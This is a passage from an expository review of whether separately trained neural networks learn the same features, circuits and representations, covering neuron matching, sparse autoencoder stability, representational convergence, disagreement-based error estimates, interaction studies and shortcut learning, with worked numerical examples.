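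### Matching neurons one by one

In *Convergent Learning*, an early study of image networks, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) compared every neuron in a layer, including those with no recognisable function. They trained four networks with the same architecture on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks differed only in their initial weights and reached almost identical accuracies (58.65% to 58.84%).

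Li and colleagues recorded each neuron's activity on the validation images and calculated its correlation with every neuron in the same layer of another network. The table shows how many neurons in the first network had no correlation above 0.5 with any neuron in the second.

| Convolutional layer | Neurons without a match |
|---|---|
| 1 | 17% |
| 2 | 37% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 4 | 92% |
| 5 | 75% |

The best-matched neurons were nearly identical in the two networks. Most neurons in the first layer had a match, but hardly any did in the fourth. This contradicts strong universality if "features" means single neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for language models trained with different random seeds, where only a small minority of neurons consistently responded to the same inputs.

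Networks can nevertheless share information that no single neuron carries alone. Suppose four neurons in network A carry independent signals $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ of equal strength, and four neurons in network B carry these mixtures:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(a+b+c+d),\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(a+b-c-d),\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b+c-d),\quad \tfrac{1}{2}(a-b-c+d)$$

Every neuron in A has a correlation of exactly 0.5 or −0.5 with every neuron in B, so no pair passes the threshold. Yet half the sum of B's four neurons is $a$, and similar sums give $b$, $c$ and $d$. The two groups carry the same information and span the same subspace, meaning that each neuron in one group is a weighted sum of the neurons in the other.

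Li and colleagues looked for such relationships by predicting each neuron in one network from a weighted sum of neurons in the other, with a penalty for using many. They needed an average of 4.7 neurons per prediction in the first layer and 2.5 in the second. They conclude that small groups of neurons in different networks span similar subspaces, although the individual neurons differ. In the third to fifth layers, the predictions were poor even without the penalty, and Li and colleagues did not know why. Shared subspaces are therefore well supported only in the first two layers, where one-to-one matches were also most common.

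### Sparse autoencoders

If single neurons are the wrong units to compare, researchers need a way to find better ones. Many neurons in language models respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to separate these responses into features. It turns a list of neuron activations $\mathbf{x}$ into a much longer list $\mathbf{f}$, in which most entries are zero, and then reconstructs the original list from it. *BehaviorBox* (2025) writes the two steps as

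$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{enc}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{enc}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\mathbf{W}_{dec} + \mathbf{b}_{dec}$$

The first step is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Training reduces the difference between $\mathbf{x}$ and $\hat{\mathbf{x}}$ while keeping few entries of $\mathbf{f}$ active, either by penalising their total size or by keeping only the $k$ largest (the TopK design). Each entry has an encoder direction, which determines what activates it, and a decoder direction, which determines what it adds to the reconstruction. Researchers treat each entry as a candidate feature and describe it using the texts that activate it.

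Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested whether these features depend on the autoencoder's random seed. They trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on the same layer of Pythia-160M. Both saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Paulo and Belrose then paired the features one to one, so as to make the paired directions as similar as possible overall. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether they compared encoder or decoder directions, and if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both cases. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two identical directions and 0 for two at right angles.)

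Only 42% of the features were shared. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features appeared in just one of them. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, 30% of the features were shared.

The two autoencoders were trained on the same network, so 42% is an upper limit on the match to expect between autoencoders trained on different networks, just as repeated runs set an upper limit for attributions. If autoencoders trained on networks A and B also matched at 42%, the method would have found no difference between the networks.

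Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in the citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and an automatically written description of it predicted its activity well. Its partner in the other autoencoder responded to short groups of characters within longer words. A researcher with only that other autoencoder might have concluded that the network had no feature for such citations.

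How much autoencoders agree also depends on their design and training. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement with an older type that penalises the total size of feature activations than with the TopK type. Agreement fell when they gave the autoencoder more features and rose when they trained it for longer. Earlier studies reported that autoencoders for GPT-2 shared over 90% of their features, but those studies used the older type and fewer features.

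*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of training data separately, by comparing autoencoders trained on small samples of activations from Gemma-2-2B, another language model, with a reference autoencoder trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, the reconstructions were only slightly worse than the reference's, but just 2% of the features closely matched features in the reference. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Two autoencoders can therefore describe a network's activations about equally well with largely different features.

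Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features of two autoencoders trained on different amounts of data become identical, apart from their order, as the data grow without limit. The proof assumes that both autoencoders have the same objective, that the samples are representative, that training comes close to the best solution, and that all the best solutions contain the same features. The last two assumptions are doubtful. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many imperfect solutions at which training can stop. But even perfect training would not guarantee the same features if the network's activations did not determine a single set of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of two features that always occur together in the data, which an autoencoder cannot reliably separate without further assumptions.

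The result therefore partly reflects the autoencoder and perhaps partly Pythia itself. If Pythia had one clearly defined set of features, a better autoencoder might find it every time. Otherwise, a method that always returned the same set would be making the same arbitrary choice each time. Ghosh and colleagues describe later work by Gerasimov and colleagues that supports a milder interpretation, in which the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small subspaces that reappear across seeds. In that case, the autoencoders differ mainly in how they divide up a shared space, as in the example with $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$.

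### When one network has several explanations

Circuits raise the same problem. Researchers often find one by removing parts of a network until only those needed to reproduce its outputs are left. If several sets of parts pass this test, the outputs don't determine which circuit is the right explanation. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability.

For example, suppose a network classifies short reviews that contain either "good" or "bad", sometimes preceded by "not". A review is negative if it contains exactly one of the words "not" and "bad". The network has four neurons, each of which outputs 1 when its condition is met and 0 otherwise:

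- P: the review contains "not", "bad" or both.
- Q: the review doesn't contain both.
- R: the review contains "not" but not "bad".
- S: the review contains "bad" but not "not".

The network labels the review negative if $P + Q + 2R + 2S$ is at least 2.

| Review | Whole network | P and Q only | R and S only | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 | Positive |
| "not good" | 4 | 2 | 2 | Negative |
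| "bad" | 4 | 2 | 2 | Negative |
| "not bad" | 1 | 1 | 0 | Positive |

Neurons P and Q are enough to give the right label every time, and so are R and S. The first pair checks that at least one of the two words is present and then that they are not both present. The second pair checks for each word without the other. The two pairs use different procedures, but either pair passes the standard test as the explanation of the network.

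Two researchers could study identical networks and conclude that they work differently, because one might find P and Q in network A while the other finds R and S in network B. Disabling neurons would not necessarily show whether the networks differ, because removing either pair leaves every label unchanged.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) shows that in small networks trained to compute logical functions, many circuits can reproduce the same network's behaviour, and a single circuit can have more than one interpretation. Exhaustive searches of this kind are possible only in very small networks, so the work does not show how many such circuits a large language model has.

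Failing to match circuits is better evidence that two networks differ if researchers search network B for the specific circuit they found in A. As with attributions, they should also run the original search on A twice. In the example, testing B for P and Q would show that both networks have them. A match is easier to interpret, because finding P and Q in both networks shows that both have that circuit, even if each also has another.

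### Do larger models become more alike?

Some researchers avoid the problem of choosing units by comparing whole representations, the lists of numbers a layer uses to encode its inputs. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models' representations become more similar as the models become more capable, even when they learn from different kinds of data. Under this hypothesis, a vision model trained on photographs and a language model trained on text would both approach the same statistical model of the world. The hypothesis goes further than universality for a single task, because the two models have different tasks.

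Huh and colleagues gave captioned images to pairs of models, with the picture going to the vision model and the caption to the language model. One of their measures, mutual nearest neighbours, finds the ten captions closest to a given caption in the language model and the ten pictures closest to its picture in the vision model. If four of the ten are the same items, the overlap is 0.4. Other measures are global and compare the similarities between all items at once. For example, if $X$ and $Y$ contain the two models' representations, with one row per item and an average of zero in each column, linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is

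$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squares of all entries in a table. A score of 1 means that the two representations have the same geometry, apart from rotation and overall scale.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that model size inflates these scores for two reasons. The first is width, the number of values a layer uses to represent each item. For two unrelated sets of random representations of 1,024 items, CKA is about 0.5 when each representation has 1,024 values and about 0.89 when each has 8,192, by a calculation that is not in the paper. Neighbour overlap depends much less on width. With 1,024 items, unrelated models share on average $10/1{,}023$ of their neighbours, or about 1%, whatever their width. The second reason is depth. Researchers usually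 compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, which tends to be higher when there are more pairs of layers.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues randomly shuffled the items in one model, so that captions no longer corresponded to pictures, and calculated the highest score again. After many shuffles, they took the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded as a threshold $\tau$, and rescaled the real score:

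$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\; 0\right)$$

Suppose a small pair of models has a score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.52, and a large pair has a score of 0.92 and a threshold of 0.90. The raw score rises by 0.32, but the corrected score rises only from 0.17 to 0.20.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that representations converge only on which items are neighbours, not on how far apart the items are.

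A correlation of 0.45 is still some way from zero, and Gröger and colleagues say that they found little evidence of global convergence, not that it doesn't occur. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the highest score across pairs of layers for chance can itself remove the global trend. This might happen, for instance, if the layers differ in how similar they look by chance. One pair of layers might score 0.50 where chance would give 0.20, while another scores 0.55 where chance would give 0.54. The highest score is 0.55 and the threshold is about 0.54, so the corrected score is close to zero even though the first pair is well above chance. Shi and colleagues conclude that the question of global convergence remains open.

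*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that neighbour overlap and CKA differ in more than scale. Neighbour overlap depends on relationships between items, such as which is closer, while CKA also depends on the size of the similarities. When neighbour overlap is high and CKA is low, models may therefore agree about which items are closer but not by how much, rather than agreeing locally but not globally. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similarity between two representations does not establish what either represents. It suggests the more modest reading that models converge on a statistical model of the structure behind their data.

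None of these measures can show that two models have the same parts. In the earlier example with four neurons, network B's mixtures preserve every distance between inputs, so the networks would get perfect scores for both CKA and neighbour overlap, even though none of their neurons passed the threshold for a match.

### Hard tasks and minimal networks

*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) argues that, under certain conditions, networks with similar representations must also have matching neurons. Its theorems formalise an idea from Cao and Yamins (2024), who reasoned that a harder task has fewer solutions, so any two solutions to it should be more alike.

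They call two layers weakly aligned if a linear formula turns one network's values into the other's, as with the mixtures of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$. Two layers are strongly aligned if each neuron in one matches a neuron in the other, apart from order and scale. Weak alignment is usually not enough for strong alignment, but it can be, depending on the function that each neuron applies to its input. The most common such function, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero.

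Suppose two neurons in network A receive $u$ and $v$, and two neurons in network B receive $u + v$ and $u - v$. The layers are weakly aligned before ReLU but not after it, because A's outputs change slope only where $u = 0$ or $v = 0$, and no weighted sum of them can change slope where $u = v$ or $u = -v$, as B's outputs do. If the next layers are weakly aligned and use all these neurons, the neurons must already have matched.

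The first theorem makes this precise. It assumes that networks A and B are weakly aligned in two successive layers. Let $m$ be the smallest number of neurons in the first of these layers that a network must use to solve the task, and let $d$ be the number that A has there. A neuron counts as used if the inputs fall on both sides of its bend and the next layer takes account of its output. The proportion of A's neurons with a match in B is then at least

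$$\frac{m}{d}$$

If the task requires 60 neurons and the layer has 100, at least 60% must match. Here $m$ measures the task's difficulty. For an easy task that requires only five neurons, just 5% would be guaranteed to match.

The second theorem requires weak alignment only at the last layer compared, such as the output. Strong alignment then spreads backwards through the earlier layers, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering. But the theorem makes a stronger assumption, that both networks are minimal, meaning roughly that no layer contains redundant neurons. The result has exceptions, but they make up a vanishingly small part of all possible parameter settings. Yamins and Nayebi infer that convergence between minimal solutions to sufficiently hard tasks is probably inevitable.

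Real networks are only approximately aligned, so another version of the theorem allows for errors, but the error at the last layer can grow with each step backwards. If it could double at each step, its square would be 256 times larger after four layers, and the guarantee might become worthless. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these growth factors for any real architecture, so nobody yet knows how much agreement the theorem guarantees in practice.

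It is equally uncertain whether real networks are minimal. Yamins and Nayebi expect that they often use a substantial proportion of the neurons in each layer, because language models' predictions keep improving as the models get larger. But disabling heads in the larger Pythia model had little effect, which suggests redundancy, and the network with neurons P, Q, R and S is clearly redundant. Yamins and Nayebi propose measuring how many neurons a task requires by pruning networks or retraining them with narrower layers. They also note that training does not choose parameters at random, so it could favour the exceptional settings, although they see no reason to expect this.

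The theorems are less informative about networks that solve a task differently. Equal accuracy is not enough for zippering to start. The two loan models, for example, are equally accurate, but no linear formula could turn one model's decisions into the other's.

In transformers, the architecture behind most language models, Yamins and Nayebi expect the neurons and attention heads within each layer to match across separately trained networks. They do not expect this of the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. A study that looks for matching units only in the residual stream could therefore miss matching neurons and attention heads.

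The theory has to account for the results of Li and colleagues, whose networks learned a fairly hard task but had almost no matching neurons in the fourth layer. Redundancy may explain this, as may differences between the networks' outputs. It may also matter where the values were recorded, at least for the poor predictions in the later layers, which Li and colleagues made from values recorded after ReLU. Yamins and Nayebi reproduce a result by Thobani and colleagues (2025), who compared similar image networks with different seeds and found them much closer to weak alignment before ReLU than after it. Repeating Li and colleagues' 2015 comparison with values from before ReLU would show how much of the mismatch remains.

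## Do patterns shared by models also hold on new data of the same kind?

Networks A and B could match neuron for neuron and still misclassify new reviews in the same way. Whether two networks share a pattern is a separate question from whether it holds on new data, so there are four possible cases. In these invented examples, half of all film reviews are negative, and a network that uses a phrase treats it as a sign of a negative review.

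| Case | Phrase | Used by | Negative share of training reviews with the phrase | Negative share of new reviews with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared and valid | "not good" | A and B | 90% | 90% |
| Shared but invalid | "sequel" | A and B | 80% | 50% |
| Unshared but valid | "walked out" | A | 95% | 95% |
| Unshared and invalid | "they said" | B | 75% | 50% |

Both networks learned from the same reviews, in which "sequel" happened to occur mostly in negative ones. In new reviews, the word is unrelated to the label. Only A uses "walked out", although it is a reliable sign of a negative review. People who walk out of a film usually also write that they want their money back, so either cue is enough, and B relies on the second.

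A pattern that models share doesn't necessarily hold on new data, or vice versa. Sharing could still be evidence that a pattern holds, if shared patterns hold more often than unshared ones. Whether they do depends on how networks come to make the same mistake.

### Which errors agreement can reveal

Imagine training a network many times with different random seeds and asking each version to rate the same review. Let $f(x)$ be one version's rating, $\bar f(x)$ the average over all versions and $y$ the right rating. The expected squared error has two parts:

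$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big] = \big(\bar f(x)-y\big)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big]$$

The first part is the squared bias, the error that remains after averaging all the versions. The second is the variance, which measures how widely they scatter. For two independent versions $f$ and $f'$, the expected squared disagreement is exactly twice the variance:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-f'(x))^2\big] = 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-\bar f(x))^2\big]$$

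The bias does not appear in this formula. If the right rating is 10 and half the versions give 7 while the other half give 9, the squared bias is 4, the variance is 1 and the error is 5. If they give 3 and 5 instead, the error is 37, but the versions disagree just as much.

Which errors count as bias depends on what changes between runs. If only the seed changes, every version learns from the same reviews, so the mistake about "sequel" is part of the bias. If each version learns from its own freshly collected reviews, few versions will make that mistake, so it becomes part of the variance and comparing versions can reveal it. A fault common to all the collections, such as labellers misreading irony, is part of the bias in both cases.

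### Estimating test error from disagreement

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that two networks disagree about new data roughly as often as each of them is wrong. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported this in 2020 for networks trained on separate datasets, and Jiang and colleagues showed that it also roughly holds for networks trained on the same data. Equal error rates don't guarantee this result. If A and B each mislabel 80 of 1,000 new reviews, they may disagree about anywhere from none (if they make the same mistakes) to 160 (if they have no mistakes in common).

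One experiment trained 100 copies of ResNet18, an image network, for each of four conditions. Each copy learned from 10,000 photographs in CIFAR-10.

| What differed between the networks | Test error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training data and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training data only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

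Disagreement between the networks gives an estimate of test error without needing labels. The estimate was about three percentage points too low when the networks had the same training data. One would expect an underestimate if part of their error came from quirks of the shared sample.

Jiang and colleagues explain the result with calibration. They treat all possible versions of a network as an ensemble, and $q$ is the share of them that label a given review positive. The ensemble is calibrated if, among all reviews with a given $q$, a fraction $q$ really are positive.

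Take 100 reviews that 80% of the versions label positive. Two randomly chosen versions disagree about such a review if the first labels it positive and the second negative, or the reverse:

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$$

If the ensemble is calibrated, 80 of the reviews are positive, and a version mislabels 20% of these on average, or 16. The other 20 are negative, and it mislabels 80% of these, or another 16. The expected error is therefore 32 out of 100, the same as the expected disagreement, because the true label is as likely to be positive as another version's vote. Both are $2q(1-q)$ for any $q$, so they are also equal over the whole test set.

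The equality holds for groups of reviews but not for individual reviews. In this group, the versions' error rate is 20% on a positive review and 80% on a negative one, while their disagreement rate is 32% on both.

Disagreement between versions of a model is a poor estimate of their error when every version makes the same mistake. Suppose 100 new reviews contain "sequel" and few other clues, so every version labels them negative, but half are positive. The disagreement is zero and the error is 50%. The ensemble is not calibrated on these reviews, because its versions all agree but are right only half the time.

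Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, give a less extreme example. A model assigns a class a probability of 20%, but the class is correct 70% of the time. With votes split this way, disagreement is still 0.32, but the error is $0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.62$, almost twice as high.

Kirsch and Gal's main objection is that the method is circular. Researchers use disagreement because they have no labels for the new data, but they need labels to check whether the ensemble is calibrated on those data. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this in the final version of their paper, which they revised after reading the criticism. Kirsch and Gal also show that expected disagreement is the error the ensemble would have if its probabilities were correct. On this reading, the theorem establishes little more than that an ensemble with accurate probabilities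 predicts its own error accurately.

To test whether calibration can be assumed, they then trained 25 wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 and examined sets of test images with increasing proportions of images the networks disagreed about. Calibration got worse as disagreement rose, even on test images from the same source as the training data. Calibration is therefore least reliable when there are many errors to estimate.

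Jiang and colleagues also prove that the gap between error and disagreement can't exceed a measure of calibration error. For the networks that differed only in initial weights, this limit was 9.8 percentage points and the actual gap was 3.0. The theory does not explain why a single pair of networks usually gives a good estimate, since an ensemble of two is very poorly calibrated. Kirsch and Gal found that test error rose almost in a straight line with disagreement and that the gap between them levelled off, so their criticism weakens the explanation more than the observation that disagreement tracks error. It is reasonable to use disagreement to estimate error where labelled tests have already shown that it does so for similar networks and data.

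This result about labels does not carry over to explanations. The seizure networks in the earlier comparison of attributions were accurate, and their predictions rarely differed, so agreement between predictions would have correctly suggested a low error rate. But their explanations had little in common, so estimating the error rate from agreement between explanations would have given too high a figure.

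### Interactions that recur in test data

Huilin Zhou and colleagues look for a direct link between interactions (the joint effects of groups of words or image patches) and performance on new data. In *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023), they call an interaction generalisable if it appears frequently in the training data and also in the test data. Their test compares different inputs to the same network, whereas Chen and colleagues compare different networks on the same input. "Walked out" would pass Zhou's test in network A but fail Chen's, because network B does not use it.

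Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions*, give the formula for this measure. They average the strength of each interaction over the training samples to get a list of values $a_1, a_2, \dots$, with separate entries for positive and negative effects. The test samples give a matching list $b_1, b_2, \dots$. The score adds up the smaller value of each pair of entries and divides the total by the sum of the larger values:

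$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i \min(a_i, b_i)}{\sum_i \max(a_i, b_i)}$$

Here the network's output is its log odds for the correct label, so an effect is positive if it raises those odds. Suppose "sequel" always has a strength of 1. Its effect is positive in 80% of the training reviews that contain it and negative in 20%, so its entries are 0.8 and 0.2. In new reviews, its entries are 0.5 and 0.5. If the word is equally common in both sets, its score is $(0.5+0.2)/(0.8+0.5)$, or about 0.54, compared with 1 for "not good".

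The choice of output is essential. If the output were the log odds of "negative" regardless of the correct label, "sequel" would also score 1, because the network reacts to it the same way in old and new reviews. The measure would then show that the reaction had persisted, but not whether it helped the network predict the correct label.

Zhou and colleagues found that interactions among a few variables usually recur in test data more reliably than interactions among many. They also report that networks that generalise poorly usually contain more interactions among many variables. *Bayesian Neural Networks Avoid Encoding Complex and Perturbation-Sensitive Concepts* (2023) uses the same kind of measure and also finds that complex interactions usually generalise worse.

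Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Difficulty for a Deep Neural Network to Learn Concepts*, offer an explanation. They add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every input variable, as a rough substitute for the natural variation between samples. An interaction among the variables in $S$ can be written as a weighted sum of terms, and the variance of the simplest term is

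$$\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\right)^{|S|} - 1$$

where $\tau$ is the distance a variable must move to count as masked. If $\sigma$ is half of $\tau$, the variance is 0.25 for one variable, 2.05 for five and 8.31 for ten. In tests on image and tabular networks, the variance of the interactions themselves also grew roughly exponentially with order. A pattern that depends on ten details is disturbed by a change in any of them, so it is less likely to have the same effect in another sample.

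Low-order interactions are also the ones that networks share most, as the earlier experiments with pairs of networks showed. Shared interactions therefore probably generalise better to new data on average, but perhaps only because sharing and generalisation both depend on order. If so, once we know that an interaction involves two words, learning that another network has it would not further help us predict whether it will hold on new reviews. Comparing shared and unshared interactions of the same order would test this. Even an interaction that involves only one word, such as "sequel", may not hold on new reviews.

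### What networks learn before and during overfitting

Networks overfit when they learn details of the training data that don't help with new data. If high-order interactions are such details, they should appear when overfitting begins. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, tracked interactions throughout training to test this. They used image networks such as AlexNet and VGG, versions of BERT trained on film reviews, and a network for three-dimensional shapes.

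Before training, most of the interaction strength was at medium orders, with little at low or high orders. In the first phase of training, the medium- and high-order interactions faded, leaving mostly low-order ones. In the second phase, the networks gradually learned interactions of higher and higher orders. It began around when the gap between training and test loss started to grow.

Ren and colleagues account for the second phase by treating training as a regression with noise. The network is trying to learn the set of interactions $w^*$ that it will have at the end, but noise in its parameters makes it uncertain when each interaction applies. They assume that the variance of this noise is $2^{|T|}\sigma^2$ for an interaction among the variables in $T$. The best solution at a given noise level is

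$$\hat w = \big(J^\top J + 2^n\,\mathrm{diag}(c)\big)^{-1} J^\top J\, w^*$$

The table $J$ records which interactions each masked input triggers, $n$ is the number of variables, and $c$ lists the noise variances. The noise penalises higher-order interactions more heavily. In the simplest case, which is not in the paper, there is only one interaction of order $k$, and the network learns a fraction $1/(1+4^k\sigma^2)$ of it. With $\sigma^2 = 0.01$, it learns 96% of a single-word interaction but only 9% of a five-word one. If $\sigma^2$ falls to 0.0001, it learns 91% of the five-word interaction. If noise falls during training, the network therefore learns simple interactions before complex ones.

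The resulting curves matched the real distributions well. However, Ren and colleagues took $w^*$ from the finished network and chose the $\sigma^2$ that gave the best match at each stage, so the theory describes the order in which interactions appear but does not predict when overfitting will start. They justify using a fixed set of target interactions by citing work on shared patterns, which found that different networks trained for the same task usually learn similar interactions. They assumed this in their model and did not test it in these experiments.

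Cheng and colleagues try to separate the interactions that generalise from those that don't. They propose that generalisable interactions have a decay-shaped distribution, with most of their strength at low orders and less at each higher one, while the distribution of the others is spindle-shaped. They trained VGG-11, VGG-16 and AlexNet on photographs and BERT-Medium on film reviews, and measured the total strength of the interactions at each order. By the end of the normal learning phase, when the loss gap was still close to zero, the distribution was decay-shaped. When they continued training into overfitting, the change in strength across orders was spindle-shaped.

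In a second set of tests, they added random noise to the parameters of trained image networks, or altered the input images slightly to mislead the networks. The interactions this produced also had a spindle-shaped distribution, which grew with the size of the disturbance.

Counting explains much of this shape. Ten variables form far more medium-sized groups than small or large ones, so if every group received a random effect of similar size, the total would be largest for medium-sized groups. A spindle is therefore good evidence that something resembles random noise, but weaker evidence that these interactions cause errors on new data.

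Finally, Cheng and colleagues fitted a sum of the two shapes to each network's distribution. The remaining error was small. When they added more noise, the spindle part grew while the decay part hardly changed. The good fit was partly to be expected, because the decay curve starts from the network's own interactions and reduces the higher orders by an adjustable amount.

Both studies measured the loss gap but only assumed that particular interactions cause it. Neither removed those interactions to see whether test error fell. Cheng and colleagues treat any interactions that appear during overfitting, or after they add noise, as non-generalisable, although some may be useful. The gap can also grow while the network improves on new data. For example, if training loss falls from 0.50 to 0.10 while test loss falls from 0.50 to 0.40, the gap grows from zero to 0.30. Some of the complex interactions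 learned in that period may have caused the improvement.

Cheng and colleagues also concede that their result describes a general trend. They can't say whether a particular interaction in the decay-shaped part generalises, or whether one in the spindle-shaped part fails to. Someone who wants to know whether "they said" generalises would still have to test it. The interaction studies of 2023, 2024 and 2025 come from overlapping teams led or supervised by Quanshi Zhang, so they don't independently confirm each other.

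### Explanations that carry over to new inputs

Other researchers ask whether an explanation made for some inputs also describes the network on others. A local explanation approximates a network near one input by a simple function, such as a weighted sum of the words. Let $g_{x'}$ be the explanation made for the input $x'$. The usual test compares it with the network at artificial variants of $x'$. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (2020) reverses the direction. It starts from a real data point $x$ and tests the explanations made for points around it, a measure called mirrored neighbourhood fidelity:

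$$\text{MNF} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[(f(x) - g_{x'}(x))^2\big]$$

Here $x'$ is a point whose neighbourhood includes $x$. A low value means that explanations made nearby also describe the network at $x$.

The paper uses this measure to bound two errors on unseen data, the network's prediction error and the explanations' error in describing the network. A simple inequality shows how the quality of explanations can be connected to the accuracy of predictions:

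$$(f(x)-y)^2 \le 2\,(f(x)-g_{x'}(x))^2 + 2\,(g_{x'}(x)-y)^2$$

If the explanation is within 0.1 of the network's output and within 0.2 of the right answer, the network's squared error is at most 0.10. Both distances must be small for this bound to be small. A network that labels every review positive is easy to explain, but its explanations predict the labels badly, so their distance from the right answers is large.

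This approach helps because simple functions have less room to memorise, so their success on training data is a better guide to new data. The advantage disappears if the neighbourhoods are so small that each explanation covers only one training example, because the explanations could then memorise the labels.

*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019) had already bounded the quality of local explanations at unseen test points. Its method trains a network to be easy to explain near every training example. The bound shows that this benefit extends to new examples if the network's output does not vary too much within each neighbourhood.

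It is easier to show that an explanation holds for artificial variants of the same input. In all 48 comparisons in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026), the error of explanations on fresh variants was within 0.005 of their error on the variants used to fit them. The explanations were therefore not merely overfitted to those variants, but this does not show whether they hold for other reviews or whether the network labels those reviews correctly. The paper adds that an explanation can be accurate on average and still be wrong in the cases it singles out. For instance, an explanation that names "not" and "good" could fit most masked versions of a review but fail on those that contain both words.

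The 2026 measure described in the first section uses real inputs. It splits the images of one behaviour into two halves and compares the most frequent explanations from each, up to five per half. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* applies the measure to five image classifiers and two datasets, one of animals and objects and one of satellite images. Each explanation is a minimal set of concepts, such as "harbour", that either is enough to preserve the prediction or changes it when removed. If each half has five explanations and four are the same, there are six distinct explanations in total, so the score is $4/6$, or about 0.67.

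The most frequent explanations were stable between halves in most cases. This is unlikely to be chance, since there were thousands of possible explanations. A more plausible concern is that a few common concepts would top the list for any set of images. When the researchers mixed images of several behaviours to check this, individual explanations covered a much smaller share of the images.

Scores were similar for correct and incorrect classifications, so an explanation can hold across hundreds of images because the network reliably classifies them correctly, or across dozens because it repeats the same mistake. The score doesn't show which is the case, because each set contains only images with the same outcome.

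### What sharing is evidence for

Sharing is evidence that a pattern is valid only if networks share invalid patterns less often than valid ones. Suppose network A uses 100 patterns, of which 60 are valid, and network B has 48 of those 60, or 80%. The shared patterns are then more likely to be valid than A's patterns overall only if B has less than 80% of A's 40 invalid patterns, which means fewer than 32.

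| Invalid patterns that B shares | Valid among shared patterns | Valid among unshared patterns |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 40 | 96% | 24% |
| 12 of 40 | 80% | 30% |
| 32 of 40 | 60% | 60% |

Sharing is strong evidence that a pattern will hold on new reviews in the first row, but no evidence in the last, where B is as likely to have A's invalid patterns as A's valid ones. Training the networks on separately collected reviews should bring the comparison closer to the first row. Researchers should also extract each network's patterns separately, so that the extraction method doesn't create the agreement.

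Under these conditions, we can reasonably infer that a shared pattern is more likely than an unshared one of the same order to hold on new data of the same kind. But even in the first row, nearly a quarter of the unshared patterns are valid, so deleting all the unshared patterns could make the network less accurate.

The inference also does not give the test error, which depends on how common each pattern is and how strongly it affects the output. A network in which 96% of the patterns are valid may still do badly if the invalid ones occur in most reviews. Disagreement between networks' predictions gives a better estimate of the error when there are no labels, provided that earlier labelled tests support it. If labels are available, the error can be measured directly. A few hundred labelled new reviews that contain "sequel" would show that only half are negative, whereas a hundred more networks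 trained on the original reviews might all repeat the mistake.

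## Do shared patterns survive a change of domain or task?

A pattern that holds on thousands of new film reviews from one website can fail on reviews from another. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data of the same kind as the training data but fails on data of a different kind.

In one example, a small network was trained to tell stars from moons. The stars in the training images were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their location. Nothing in the training images indicated that shape was the intended rule. A second network with a different random seed would have had the same information,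 so it could easily have learned the same shortcut.

### Five classifiers that agree

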